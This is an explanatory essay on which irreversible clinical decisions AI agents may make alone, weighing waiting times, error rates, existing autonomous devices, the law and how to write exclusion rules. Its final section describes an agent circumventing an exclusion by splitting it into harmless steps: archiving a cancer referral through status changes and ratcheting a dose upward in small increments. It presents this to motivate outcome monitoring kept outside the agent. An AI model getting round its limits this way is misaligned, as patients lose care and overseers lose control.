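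More accurate software could even make the problem of responsibility worse, because the more people trust it, the more careless a doctor who overruled it will look to a jury.

The AMA's statements reflect this division. In June it adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, according to Physicians Practice (2026). By October it was saying that agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce reported. The October position follows from the arguments about waiting and rare errors, because evidence could resolve both. A permanent bar on autonomous decisions would have to rest on the arguments about responsibility and the patient's values.

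The patient's values matter most in decisions such as whether to have a major operation or withdraw life support, which the hypothetical practice's renewal agent will never handle. They matter less when the agent has misread a letter and is about to close a request for apixaban, which the patient, the hospital and the practice all want continued. For such errors, the case for leaving the decision to a clinician rests on missing information, untested software and current law, all of which could change within a few years.

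## The case against a fixed exclusion

Keeping a decision with a clinician does little good if the clinician can't see the patient for three weeks. A fixed exclusion, one that no evidence can lift, would keep patients waiting even after the reasons for the rule had disappeared. Critics can point to the harm caused by delay, clinicians' errors, the grave decisions medicine already leaves to machines, and how poorly any fixed list accounts for differences between cases.

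### Harm from waiting

The argument from delay runs as follows:

1. Some patients die or suffer permanent injury because they wait too long for a clinician or never see one.
2. Clinicians are scarce, so reserving decisions to them makes more patients wait.
3. An agent could decide at once.
4. An exclusion therefore does irreversible harm of its own, though no log records it as an error.

Waits to see a doctor are long in many American cities. Callers for AMN Healthcare's *2025 Survey of Physician Appointment Wait Times* (2025) tried to book new-patient appointments in 15 large cities. The average wait across six specialties was 31 days, 19% longer than in 2022, according to Advisory Board (2025). AMN is a staffing firm, so it benefits when people believe that doctors are scarce. Its survey also found a shorter average wait for family doctors, which Medical Economics reports was 23.5 days,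 up from 20.6 in 2022 but down from 29.3 in 2017.

About 92 million Americans live in areas that the federal government classes as short of primary care, according to HRSA's *State of the Primary Care Workforce, 2025*. The agency projects a shortage of 70,610 primary care physicians by 2038 but a surplus of 72,910 nurse practitioners, which weakens the second premise. If nurse practitioners can make the reserved decisions, a shortage of doctors need not lengthen the wait, although the surplus nurse practitioners may not live where the shortages are.

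The third premise can also fail. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026) links 15,860 deaths in England in 2025 to long waits in emergency departments. The College calculated that number by assuming one extra death for every 72 of the 1.14 million patients who waited at least 12 hours for admission. Most of these patients were waiting for a hospital bed, so an agent that decided faster would only have moved them into the queue for beds sooner.

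In the hypothetical practice, reserving two blood-thinner requests a day takes 20 minutes and doesn't have to delay anyone. Software can also shorten queues without making the most serious decisions. According to The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026), John Pandolfino, a reflux specialist at Northwestern University, found that many patients who had waited weeks for an appointment didn't need a specialist, and built an AI tool to address this. Such a tool still needs a check on the patients it turns away, but it can free a specialist's time for the others.

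The argument is much stronger where no clinician is available to make the decision. PHTI's *Clinical AI* (2026), which came out of a workshop that included technology developers and investors, recommends comparing autonomous AI with the care patients get today rather than with ideal care. Only one in four Americans with high blood pressure has it under control, so without an agent to adjust their tablets, many patients would get no adjustment.

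Comparing an agent with no clinician at all sets a low standard, though, and clinics can create the shortage that justifies it. A clinic that replaces its night nurse with an agent can later say, truthfully, that patients would otherwise have nobody at night. Robert Wachter, a physician who studies AI in medicine, expects AI-only care to become medicine's "economy class". If regulators accept weaker evidence wherever doctors are scarce, poorer and rural patients will bear most of the risk.

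### Comparing expected harm

If an agent would seriously harm fewer patients than the clinicians who would otherwise decide, reserving the decision for clinicians leads to avoidable deaths. This argument assumes that a practice should choose whichever decision-maker is expected to cause the least harm, and that for some grave decisions this is the agent.

For each way of making a decision, expected harm is

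Σ (chance of an error × chance that it injures the patient × severity of the injury) + harm from waiting

where the sum covers every kind of error. Suppose patients send messages about new symptoms, and someone has to decide which of them need care the same day. The numbers below are invented and count deaths and lasting injuries, including those that waiting causes.

| Who decides | Serious harms per 100,000 messages |
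|---|---|
| A rested clinician, the same day | 20 |
| The agent, at once | 30 |
| A tired clinician at the end of a long day | 40 |
| Nobody until Monday | 70 |

The agent is worse than a rested clinician. But suppose that, under an exclusion, a rested clinician reads half of the messages, a tired one reads 30%, and the other 20% wait until Monday. The expected harm is then

0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 36

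so the exclusion causes six more serious harms than letting the agent decide everything. A mixed rule is better than both. If rested clinicians keep their half and the agent takes the rest, the figure falls to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 25. The comparison therefore counts against a blanket exclusion without supporting blanket delegation.

#### Severity

Counting serious harms treats a death and a lost kidney as equal. Suppose the 36 harms under the exclusion are 12 deaths and 24 lasting injuries, while the agent's 30 are 20 deaths and 10 lasting injuries. If a death counts as w times as bad as a lasting injury, the agent does less harm only when

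20w + 10 < 12w + 24

or when w is below 1.75. Most people would probably put w higher than that, and would then prefer the exclusion even though it harms more patients.

Malpractice insurers grade injuries on a scale that puts losing an eye or a kidney at 6, paraplegia at 7 and death at 9. The scale ranks injuries but can't be used to set w, because it doesn't measure how much worse a death is than a lost kidney. A practice has to make that judgement itself, preferably before it sees the agent's results.

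#### How often clinicians are wrong

Clinicians' accuracy, the standard an AI agent would have to match, is lower than patients may assume. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimated that missed or late diagnoses kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year. They multiplied the number of new cases of 15 dangerous diseases, such as stroke, sepsis and lung cancer, by published rates of error and harm, then scaled up the result to cover all diseases. Their plausible range was 598,000 to just over a million, and more conservative assumptions gave 549,000. The case counts date from 2012 to 2014.

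That is about 250 people per 100,000 each year across all settings, including hospitals. The rate in general practice looks much lower. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* cites a British estimate of 35.6 cases of avoidable significant harm per 100,000 patients a year, about 60% of them from diagnostic errors. At the high end, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found errors in 52 of 347 hospital patients, with major harm in five. A vendor could make almost any agent look good by choosing which of these rates to compare it with.

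A fair comparison of agents and clinicians needs similar patients, clinicians working under their usual conditions, and reviewers who grade the harm without knowing who made each decision. It must also include the cases the agent hands over. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises a study of virtual urgent care that favoured AI, partly because the software made no recommendation in 21% of cases and the judges knew which advice came from it. If an agent declines the hardest fifth of cases, its error rate on the rest can't fairly be compared with clinicians' error rate on all cases.

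The comparison also needs a very large trial. About 1.4 million messages in each group would be needed for an 80% chance of showing that 30 harms per 100,000 is lower than 36. If the agent halved the harm, about 130,000 in each group would be enough. A modest advantage could therefore save many lives across a country and still be too small for any single health system to detect. That is frustrating for advocates of autonomy, but it would be just as hard to detect that an agent was modestly worse than clinicians.

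### The advocates and their interests

The best-known recent case for autonomy is the August 2026 JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that in the thinking parts of medicine, AI alone will probably give better care than doctors, with or without AI. They expect it to be ready for some, perhaps many, clinical workflows by 2030.

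Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which sells AI-based care, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Their financial interest is a reason to look closely at the evidence they chose, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Much of the evidence concerns diagnosis from written cases. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty internists scored 15.9% on a subset of them. In the Microsoft study described earlier, the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which doctors normally consult on difficult cases. The most relevant study is a small randomised trial from 2023 in which a voice assistant adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Patients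 using it reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days with standard care. Adjusting one drug towards a measurable target is a narrow task, but the software was changing patients' actual treatment.

The four authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that adversarial tests still produce unpredictable behaviour. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that they rely on studies that measure process, such as choosing the right test, when better process often fails to improve patients' health. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, which improved clinicians' notes without a detectable effect on treatment failure. The physician Vinay Prasad, however, thinks the essay's central claim is entirely possible and was surprised that anyone would deny it.

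Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI that tools that help clinicians work faster can only partly make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors. He said that closing the gap requires systems that handle some care with little or no supervision.

Companies and governments are also investing in autonomy. Oura agreed to pay $625 million in cash for Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company (Pennic, 2026, *Oura Acquires Counsel Health for $625M*). The US government's ADVOCATE programme aims to build autonomous agents for heart disease and take them through FDA authorisation in roughly three years. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, a physician's reply to the programme, Goel (2026) objects that people who have never sat with these patients are deciding their fate.

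ALEC, a group of state legislators and businesses, has a model bill called the *Clinical AI Services Act* that would recognise autonomous AI as a type of healthcare provider. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) includes a finding that regulations must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents. The institute's founder, Joe Lonsdale, is a technology investor, so it isn't neutral either. But the worry about protecting incumbents is reasonable, because doctors' associations defend rules that keep work with their members, and a fixed exclusion would give them no reason to look at new evidence.

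### Machines that already decide

Medicine has left some grave decisions to machines for decades, and critics of exclusion draw an analogy:

1. Some devices make high-stakes decisions without a clinician approving each one.
2. Doctors and regulators accept this because tests showed that the devices work well enough.
3. An agent could pass tests that are just as demanding.
4. A rule that excludes agents whatever their results therefore treats similar machines differently.

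| Device | What it decides | How narrow the task is | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| External defibrillator | Whether to shock a person who has collapsed | One electrical signal; shock or no shock | The manufacturer for defects; Good Samaritan laws protect most bystanders |
| Implanted defibrillator | When to shock the patient's heart | Heart rhythm, within limits a doctor sets | The doctor for settings; the manufacturer for defects |
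| Closed-loop insulin pump | How much background insulin to give every few minutes | One drug and one main measurement | The manufacturer for defects; clinician and patient for settings |
| Diabetic eye screening | Whether to refer the patient | Photographs of the retina; two possible results | The manufacturer, by contract |
| Reporting of normal chest X-rays | Whether a radiologist needs to look | Signs off only the clearest normal images | The manufacturer for defects; the hospital for how it uses the software |

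The liability column simplifies the law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest form of approval, a category that includes implanted defibrillators. An injured patient may then have nobody to sue, so people have sometimes accepted a machine's decision without settling who pays for injuries.

Manufacturers test external defibrillators on recordings of heart rhythms that experts have labelled. In the Public Access Defibrillation Trial (2004), 30 of 128 people survived a cardiac arrest at sites where volunteers had resuscitation training and defibrillators, compared with 15 of 107 at sites where volunteers had only the training. With most models, a bystander must press a button to deliver the shock but can't check the machine's reading.

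Implanted defibrillators show that a machine can make serious mistakes and still be worth using. In MADIT-II (2002), a trial of 1,232 people with hearts weakened by a heart attack, 14.2% of those with the device died over an average of 20 months, against 19.8% of those without it. About one in nine patients with a defibrillator received at least one unnecessary shock. An assessment based only on these errors might have rejected the device, even though it reduced expected harm overall.

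The evidence for closed-loop insulin is about blood sugar. In a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes (Brown and colleagues, 2019), those using the system increased their time in the target range from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. Users of these systems usually still have to tell the pump when they eat.

The FDA authorised the first autonomous eye-screening system in 2018. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018). *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes in primary care and compared the software with expert readings of more detailed images. The software detected 87.2% of cases of more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients. The FDA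 accepted that miss rate in a disease that usually progresses slowly. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the manufacturer's acceptance of liability exceptional.

Later work suggests that autonomy can reduce the harm from waiting. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial in which every young person offered the autonomous eye exam completed screening. It also notes a drawback, that no clinician reads the images and gives feedback on the software's mistakes. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report on three studies of a newer system with more than 1,200 patients, though some of the team work for the company that makes it.

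Software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself gained European certification in 2022. Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran it on old images from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images and could have signed off 28% of the normal ones, or about 8% of all the X-rays. The software is designed to miss very few abnormal images, so it leaves most normal ones to radiologists. The results didn't affect anyone's care, so the study can't show what would have happened to patients if the software had passed their abnormal X-rays.

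#### Whether the analogy extends to agents

The first two premises are sound, and automated defibrillators are the clearest case. Whether to give a shock is a high-stakes decision, and nobody could correct a wrong one in time. If a human always had to make such decisions, a bystander would have to wait for a doctor while someone's heart had stopped.

The third premise is much harder to defend for a general-purpose language-model agent. A defibrillator reads the same kind of signal from everyone, so engineers can collect recordings of nearly every rhythm it will encounter, but nobody can collect every letter a hospital might send. Digital Health Insights reports that, according to the FDA, methods for software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit generative AI. Bressman, Shachar and Stern note in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) that most of the more than 1,000 AI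 tools the agency has cleared do narrow, well-defined tasks.

A practice could limit the hypothetical renewal agent to repeating the last prescription or passing the request to a clinician, which would give it two possible outputs, like the eye-screening system. But its inputs would still include anything a patient or a hospital might write. The agent would also have to find the relevant letter before interpreting it, whereas someone gives the eye-screening system its photographs. If the vendor changes the model every month, the tested version would be replaced before a trial as long as MADIT-II could finish.

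In August the FDA asked for comments on a different approach. It would judge generative AI devices by their degree of autonomy and the consequences of a wrong output, according to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. Developers would then show competence in stages, loosely modelled on how doctors train. The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, doesn't set policy, so an agent has no settled test to pass yet.

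The existing devices therefore undermine the claim that only a person may make a grave decision, but they provide almost no evidence that a language-model agent would make one well.

### What a fixed list gets wrong

As Utah's drug list showed, harm depends on the patient as well as the drug. It also depends on timing. Suppose a rule bars the agent from handling any request for a blood thinner. A patient whose health and prescription haven't changed requests more apixaban on Friday evening, takes the last tablet that night, and then goes three days without the drug. On the stroke rates given earlier, a gap of that length causes about one extra stroke in 6,000 patients. If one such gap occurred each week at each of 1,000 practices, the rule would cause about nine strokes a year. It might still be worth having, but only if it prevented more harm than that by stopping renewals that should have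 been refused.

The same rule would let through dangerous requests that look routine. A patient who asks for a mild laxative for the third time in two months and mentions weight loss may have bowel cancer.

A list of excluded decisions can also remain in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. In the early 1960s, American hospitals generally left defibrillation to doctors. Patients died before a doctor could reach them, so the new coronary care units trained nurses to do it. Ambulance crews later began doing it too, and eventually so did bystanders using automated defibrillators. A permanent rule based on the danger of a shock would have prevented these changes, even though waiting was more dangerous.

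However, a blunt rule is easy to enforce. An exception for "safe" cases needs someone to decide which cases are safe, and if the agent decides, the practice has let it set its own limits. Exceptions based on fixed facts partly avoid this problem. The record system could let the agent renew apixaban only when the dose is unchanged and no hospital letter has arrived since the last prescription, and never let it refuse a renewal. That would help the Friday patient, but no such rule would catch the laxative request, which needs a check on what patients write. The objection justifies writing narrower rules and reviewing them regularly, but not abandoning rules altogether.

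### A default that evidence can rebut

A middle option between a permanent ban and case-by-case permission is for clinicians to keep irreversible decisions unless someone shows that an agent makes them at least as safely, for specified patients in a specified setting. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to delegate, because an irreversible mistake can't be corrected when later evidence reveals it.

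Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a version of this in JAMA in April, four months before Emanuel's more sweeping essay. They would license autonomous clinical AI somewhat as states license doctors. As Bergman explained to Penn LDI, an agent for a rural clinic would first have to match the median human score on the US medical licensing exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it passed, it would receive a licence for defined tasks in that setting, which regulators would renew every year or two. In Bergman's example, the agent could take histories and recommend next steps but couldn't prescribe without a clinician.

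The supervised period is the valuable part, since exam scores are weak evidence of how an agent performs in live work. With monthly updates, a yearly licence could cover a dozen versions of the model when regulators had tested only one. The proposal also depends on a federal office that Congress hasn't created. Until it does, Bergman wants health systems to test agents on their own patients.

People who accept a default exclusion may still disagree about how quickly to relax it. PHTI recommends testing new tools on lower-risk patients first and then moving quickly to higher-risk patients, who have the most to gain. These patients also have the most to lose from a rare fault, and good results in lower-risk patients provide little information about such faults. Moving quickly makes sense where the alternative is no care at all, but a practice whose clinicians can already read every dangerous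 request carefully has much less reason to hurry.

A default exclusion can also prevent researchers from gathering the evidence that would rebut it, because nobody can measure what happens when an agent acts alone if no agent is allowed to. Shadow mode and planted cases can supply much of this evidence without risk to patients, but they can't show how patients respond to an agent's decisions. Researchers could study that by running a supervised trial where patients now wait weeks or see nobody, and comparing the agent's results with current outcomes there. If the agent did better, that would justify lifting the exclusion in those places, but not in a practice where a rested clinician could have answered the same day.

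## Which decisions to exclude now, and what would lift an exclusion

A practice that keeps irreversible decisions with clinicians by default must still decide which actions the rule covers and what evidence would change it. Researchers in kidney medicine and in rheumatology have published proposals for what an agent may do alone. Both rest on the researchers' judgement, because trials of such agents are lacking.

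### Two specialty lists

Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, sort an agent's actions into three tiers by risk. The agent may monitor test results, spot missing tests and draft documents on its own. A clinician has to confirm any action with moderate consequences, such as a dose change that follows a guideline. Only clinicians may make certain decisions, including whether to start or stop drugs that suppress the immune system and whether to step up care for a critically ill patient. Thongprayoon and colleagues would also write a few limits into ordinary code that the language model cannot override. One would block any potassium prescription for a patient whose blood potassium is above 5.5 mEq/L, since too much potassium can stop the heart.

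*From chat to act* (Madrid-García, Benavent and Merino-Barbancho, 2025) proposes that a person approve treatment changes and medication orders, but that an agent be allowed to confirm appointments and handle refill notifications by itself. A refill notification presumably tells the patient about a prescription without authorising one, so the proposal doesn't support letting an agent send renewals.

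The two proposals disagree in several places:

| | Thongprayoon and colleagues | Madrid-García and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a drug that suppresses the immune system | The agent only advises (A1) | The agent may prepare the order for a clinician to approve (A2) |
| Arranging a further test | A clinician confirms it | In one example, the agent books an ultrasound by itself |
| As agents improve | Limits may vary with the system's maturity, but clinicians keep high-risk decisions | Supervision eases, and high-risk uses come last |

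The rheumatology example is more convincing for tests. The patient may have giant-cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause sudden and permanent blindness. The patient could lose their sight if the ultrasound is late, which is worse than wasting an appointment on an unnecessary one. The kidney tiers are safer for starting drugs, because a clinician can approve a prepared order with one click and reviewers often accept wrong advice.

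Madrid-García and colleagues would also let an agent flag urgent messages for staff and handle routine requests alone. The agent would then decide which messages nobody needs to read, and it could miss a heart attack by treating a message as routine. They don't say how many correct cases would justify easing supervision, so a practice has to choose that number itself.

### Twelve actions and their limits

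The table gives the highest level of delegation defensible now for each of twelve actions. At A0 the agent only supplies information, at A1 it advises a clinician, at A2 it prepares each action for a clinician to approve, and at A3 it acts alone within fixed limits.

The last column gives the basis for each limit. "Guidance" means a published proposal or professional policy supports the limit, and "law" means a legal rule supports it. "Reasoning" means the limit is based only on the likely harm and the time available to correct it. The conditions for changing a limit are all based on reasoning, and another practice could reasonably choose different numbers.

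| Action | Worst likely harm | Correction window | Highest level now | What would change it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a routine appointment | A delayed visit | Days to weeks | A3 | Back to A2 if urgent patients end up in routine slots | Guidance |
| Renewing a routine medicine at the same dose | Injury from a drug the patient should have stopped | Days for most drugs | A2 | A clean pilot, plus legal and insurance confirmation | Guidance |
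| Telling a patient that a result is normal | A missed disease | Days to months | A2 | 3,000 correct messages, including results that are normal but falling | Guidance |
| Changing a dose | Overdose or loss of treatment | Hours to weeks | A2 | A trial for that drug, with fixed upper and lower limits | Guidance |
| Starting or stopping a high-risk drug | Stroke, bleeding or serious infection | Sometimes a few days | A1 | For anticoagulants, 600 correct proposals and then a supervised trial | Guidance, though the lists disagree |
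| Renewing a controlled drug, such as an opioid | Fatal overdose | Hours | A2 | A change in federal rules, then a trial | Law |
| Telling a patient with urgent symptoms to wait | Death | Minutes to hours | A1, to a clinician only | A large controlled trial, starting where patients now get no same-day answer | Guidance |
| Closing a cancer referral | Loss of a chance of cure | Weeks to months, but staff may not notice in time | A1 | 3,000 referrals the agent would have closed, none of which led to a cancer diagnosis | Reasoning |
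| Discharging a patient from hospital | Death at home | Hours to days | A1 | A randomised trial that counts deaths and emergency readmissions | Reasoning |
| Deciding to operate | Death or lasting injury | None once the surgeon has done the damage | A1 | Trials showing better selection of patients, and a patient who freely chooses an agent | Reasoning |
| Detaining or treating someone against their will | Loss of liberty | None, because nobody can give back the lost days | A0 | A change in law; accuracy alone would not be enough | Law and guidance |
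| Limiting life support | Death | None after death | A1 | The patient's own advance agreement, as well as evidence | Reasoning |

The hypothetical practice could try to move renewals, normal results and dose changes to A3 through a pilot or a trial. It excludes the eight actions from high-risk drugs downwards.

Normal results look safer than they are. *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) reports a second-hand story that a delegate told at the AMA's June meeting. In it, an AI program mistook a haemoglobin result of 11.2 for an HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and diagnosed diabetes. A similar mix-up could make an abnormal result look normal. A fixed rule that checks the test's code and units would prevent that, but it would not help a patient whose haemoglobin has fallen for a year and is still just inside the normal range. The AMA's existing policy, reprinted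 in its *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), requires a physician's final review of anything AI writes on the physician's behalf, which supports A2.

The agent may tell a patient with urgent symptoms to call an ambulance at any hour, but it must not tell the patient to wait. This limit fits Pan and colleagues' advice on urgent care. The practice should still count the ambulance calls, because sending patients to hospital unnecessarily also does harm.

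Detention is at A0 because even advice from an AI could harm patients. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, tells clinicians not to use risk scores to predict suicide. If doctors detain a patient partly because of a wrong score, the patient can't simply go elsewhere.

Researchers can test an agent's decisions to close cancer referrals without endangering anyone. The agent marks the referrals it would have closed, but every patient still sees the specialist. If 3,000 marked referrals lead to no cancer diagnosis, the true rate of missed cancers is probably below one in 1,000. At 50 marked referrals a year, the hypothetical practice would need 60 years to reach 3,000, so it would have to pool its results with other practices.

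### What the law already reserves to people

A practice can't lift an exclusion that the law requires, whatever evidence it has. US federal rules let staff prepare an electronic prescription for a controlled drug, but only the registered prescriber may sign it. To sign, the prescriber has to prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a physical token. Giving the token to an agent would break the rules, because the prescriber may not share it.

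In England, two doctors normally have to recommend detaining a patient for treatment under the Mental Health Act. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work. A practice in Illinois should ask a lawyer how its renewal agent may respond to a patient who requests antidepressants and describes feeling hopeless.

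Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent professional has to make that decision. Lawyers generally read the rule as allowing automatic approvals. A practice could handle renewals the same way, letting software approve them but requiring a person to decide any refusal, because a wrongful refusal is often harder to notice than a wrongful approval. The AMA's delegates want similar limits elsewhere, and in June they opposed letting AI replace physician review in coverage decisions, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).

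European law is less specific about medical decisions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor, override and stop them. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, so an agent at A3 could comply. The requirement was due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but EU institutions have moved to delay it until August 2028.

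Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, even patients who have consented to an automated decision can already give their own view, contest the result and ask for a person to step in. Adding a quick human sign-off may not exempt a practice from the article. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same logic, if a clinician approves a draft every five seconds, the decisions may still count as automated.

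The FDA regulates products and does not require that people make particular decisions. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it supports a health professional who can independently review the basis for its advice. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance and relaxed its approach to some tools that offer a single recommendation. An agent that sends prescriptions without professional review still can't rely on this exemption, so it may need FDA authorisation. The AMA has called for the FDA to base its oversight of generative AI on risk.

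### Whether to license AI

Lawmakers could remove some of these barriers by licensing AI to practise medicine. A March 2026 proposal in the AMA's private-practice section called for model laws against replacing physicians with AI in prescribing or managing care. It also called for stopping the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling licences for AI "providers".

In June, AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026) recommended one substitute for three resolutions, including one with the same title. The policy delegates adopted that month was milder than the March proposal. It committed the AMA to press for laws that put AI tools under the treating physician's direction, and to study the licensing of autonomous AI. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, who spoke for the American Academy of Family Physicians, had preferred further study to a resolution, but she also said that AI refills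 for conditions such as diabetes and depression were "not merely administrative transactions". By November the AMA had gone further and adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

By contrast, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA had authorised the product and the state allowed it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first. Of the proposals to license AI, Bergman and colleagues' is more useful to a practice than the model bills from ALEC and the Cicero Institute, because its supervised period would produce evidence about the agent in the setting where it will work.

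The AMA's October framework requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce reported. This is compatible with the AMA's November policy if "authority" means permission to do a particular task. A nurse can adjust insulin under a protocol without a medical licence, and an agent could send metformin renewals without one. The two positions seem to conflict if "authority" means a licence, because the November policy appears to rule out licensing AI whatever the evidence.

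A licence would therefore settle less than either side suggests. It could remove a legal obstacle for the hypothetical practice but would not show that the agent can read the local hospital's scanned letters.

### How to write an exclusion

An exclusion needs enough detail that a receptionist, a vendor and a new doctor would all apply it in the same way. The hypothetical practice could write its rule on anticoagulants like this:

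| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Class of action | Anything that could leave a patient without an anticoagulant that a clinician has prescribed, including refusing, closing, delaying or failing to pass on a request |
| Who decides | A clinician who could make the decision without the agent and has read the latest hospital letter |
| What the agent may do | Collect letters and test results, suggest a decision, and warn staff when a patient is about to run out |
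| Emergency exception | If the patient has less than two days of tablets left and no clinician replies within two hours, the agent alerts the on-call doctor and asks the pharmacist about an emergency supply |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or within ten working days of a new model version, clinical guideline or relevant trial |
| Evidence that lifts it | 600 proposals from one model version without a wrong stop, correct handling of every planted letter, and a supervised trial |
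| Who may lift it | The partners, after a clinician who did not run the pilot has checked the results |

The rule should define the **class of action** by what happens to the patient. For example, a rule against "discontinuing apixaban" would not cover an agent that closes a renewal request, because the drug would stay on the patient's medicines list while the patient ran out of tablets.

**The person who decides.** The AMA's policy on AI defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. The ability to do the work without AI is a sensible test, but requiring a physician would exclude the pharmacists and nurse practitioners who manage anticoagulants in many clinics. The policy also calls for physicians to use their judgement earlier in a patient's care as the potential harm grows. For anticoagulants, that could mean reading the hospital's letter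 before seeing the agent's suggestion.

**Emergencies.** An exception should let the agent call for help or keep an existing treatment going while it finds a clinician. It should not let the agent make the excluded decision because nobody has answered, or a practice could trigger the exception by leaving its phone unattended. Thongprayoon and colleagues reserve stepping up care for critically ill patients to clinicians, but hospitals must word such a rule so that an agent that notices a patient deteriorating can still summon a clinician.

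The AMA wants insurers to audit their AI tools every year and whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. A practice could review its agent's exclusions and permissions on the same schedule. If nobody does the review, exclusions should stay in force and permissions should lapse, so that the agent doesn't keep authority that nobody decided to renew. Any clinician should also be able to demand a review when new evidence appears, so that an exclusion doesn't remain after the reasons for it are gone.

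**The evidence.** More dangerous decisions need more evidence. Let h be the chance that a wrong decision seriously harms the patient, and t the highest rate of serious harm the practice will accept. The agent's error rate then has to be below t/h. By the rule of three, n decisions without an error rule out error rates above about 3/n, so the practice needs at least

n = 3h/t

On the earlier estimate, wrongly stopping an anticoagulant causes a stroke or other clot in about one patient in 500 within a month. If the practice accepts one such event per 100,000 decisions, it needs

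3 × (1/500) × 100,000 = 600

decisions without a wrong stop. At two a day, that would take about 14 months. Suppose instead that one in ten patients with urgent symptoms would die or suffer lasting injury if the agent wrongly told them to wait. The same limit would then require 30,000 decisions without an error.

These are minimum numbers, for the same reasons as in a pilot. Ten practices could collect 600 decisions in about six weeks if the vendor kept the same version running throughout. The calculation also leaves out patients who bleed because the agent wrongly continued a drug, so the practice would need to count them separately.

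An exclusion should be lifted for one action and one group of patients at a time. Evidence from people who take apixaban for an irregular heartbeat doesn't show that the agent can handle someone with a mechanical heart valve, who usually needs warfarin.

### Splitting a decision into harmless steps

An agent can get around an exclusion without breaking any single rule. Suppose the hypothetical practice forbids its agent to close cancer referrals but allows it to do routine administration:

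1. The agent marks a referral as "awaiting information" because the form lacks a phone number.
2. It sends the patient a standard message asking for the number.
3. After 14 days without a reply, it changes the status to "no response".
4. A monthly clean-up archives every request with that status.

The patient never sees a specialist, even though nobody decided that they shouldn't. This can happen without the agent intending it, if it has been given the goal of keeping the queue short and each step shortens the queue. A vendor or an overworked manager could also design the workflow this way, deliberately or not.

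Small changes can add up in the same way. If the agent may change a dose by up to 10% without approval, eight 10% increases in a row would more than double it. The record system should therefore compare each new dose with the last one a clinician signed, not the last one the agent set.

Several agents can also share a decision. Madrid-García and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent sorts referrals, another interprets ultrasound scans and a third calculates a dose of methotrexate. If the dose harms the patient, each vendor can blame another part of the chain. Madrid-García and colleagues also cite a proposal to let an agent take only as many unsupervised steps as tests have shown to be safe. That would help with long chains, but it might not have saved the cancer referral, which disappeared in four steps over several weeks.

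Checking the outcome is more reliable than checking each step. Every morning, the record system could list the patients who had an active cancer referral or anticoagulant prescription the day before but no longer do. It would leave out changes a clinician had signed and send the rest to the clinical owner. This list would catch the archived referral however it came to be archived. A second list, of referrals without an appointment after a week, would catch it at step 2, when there may still be time to book the patient in. Both lists have to run outside the agent, which should have no permission to edit them.
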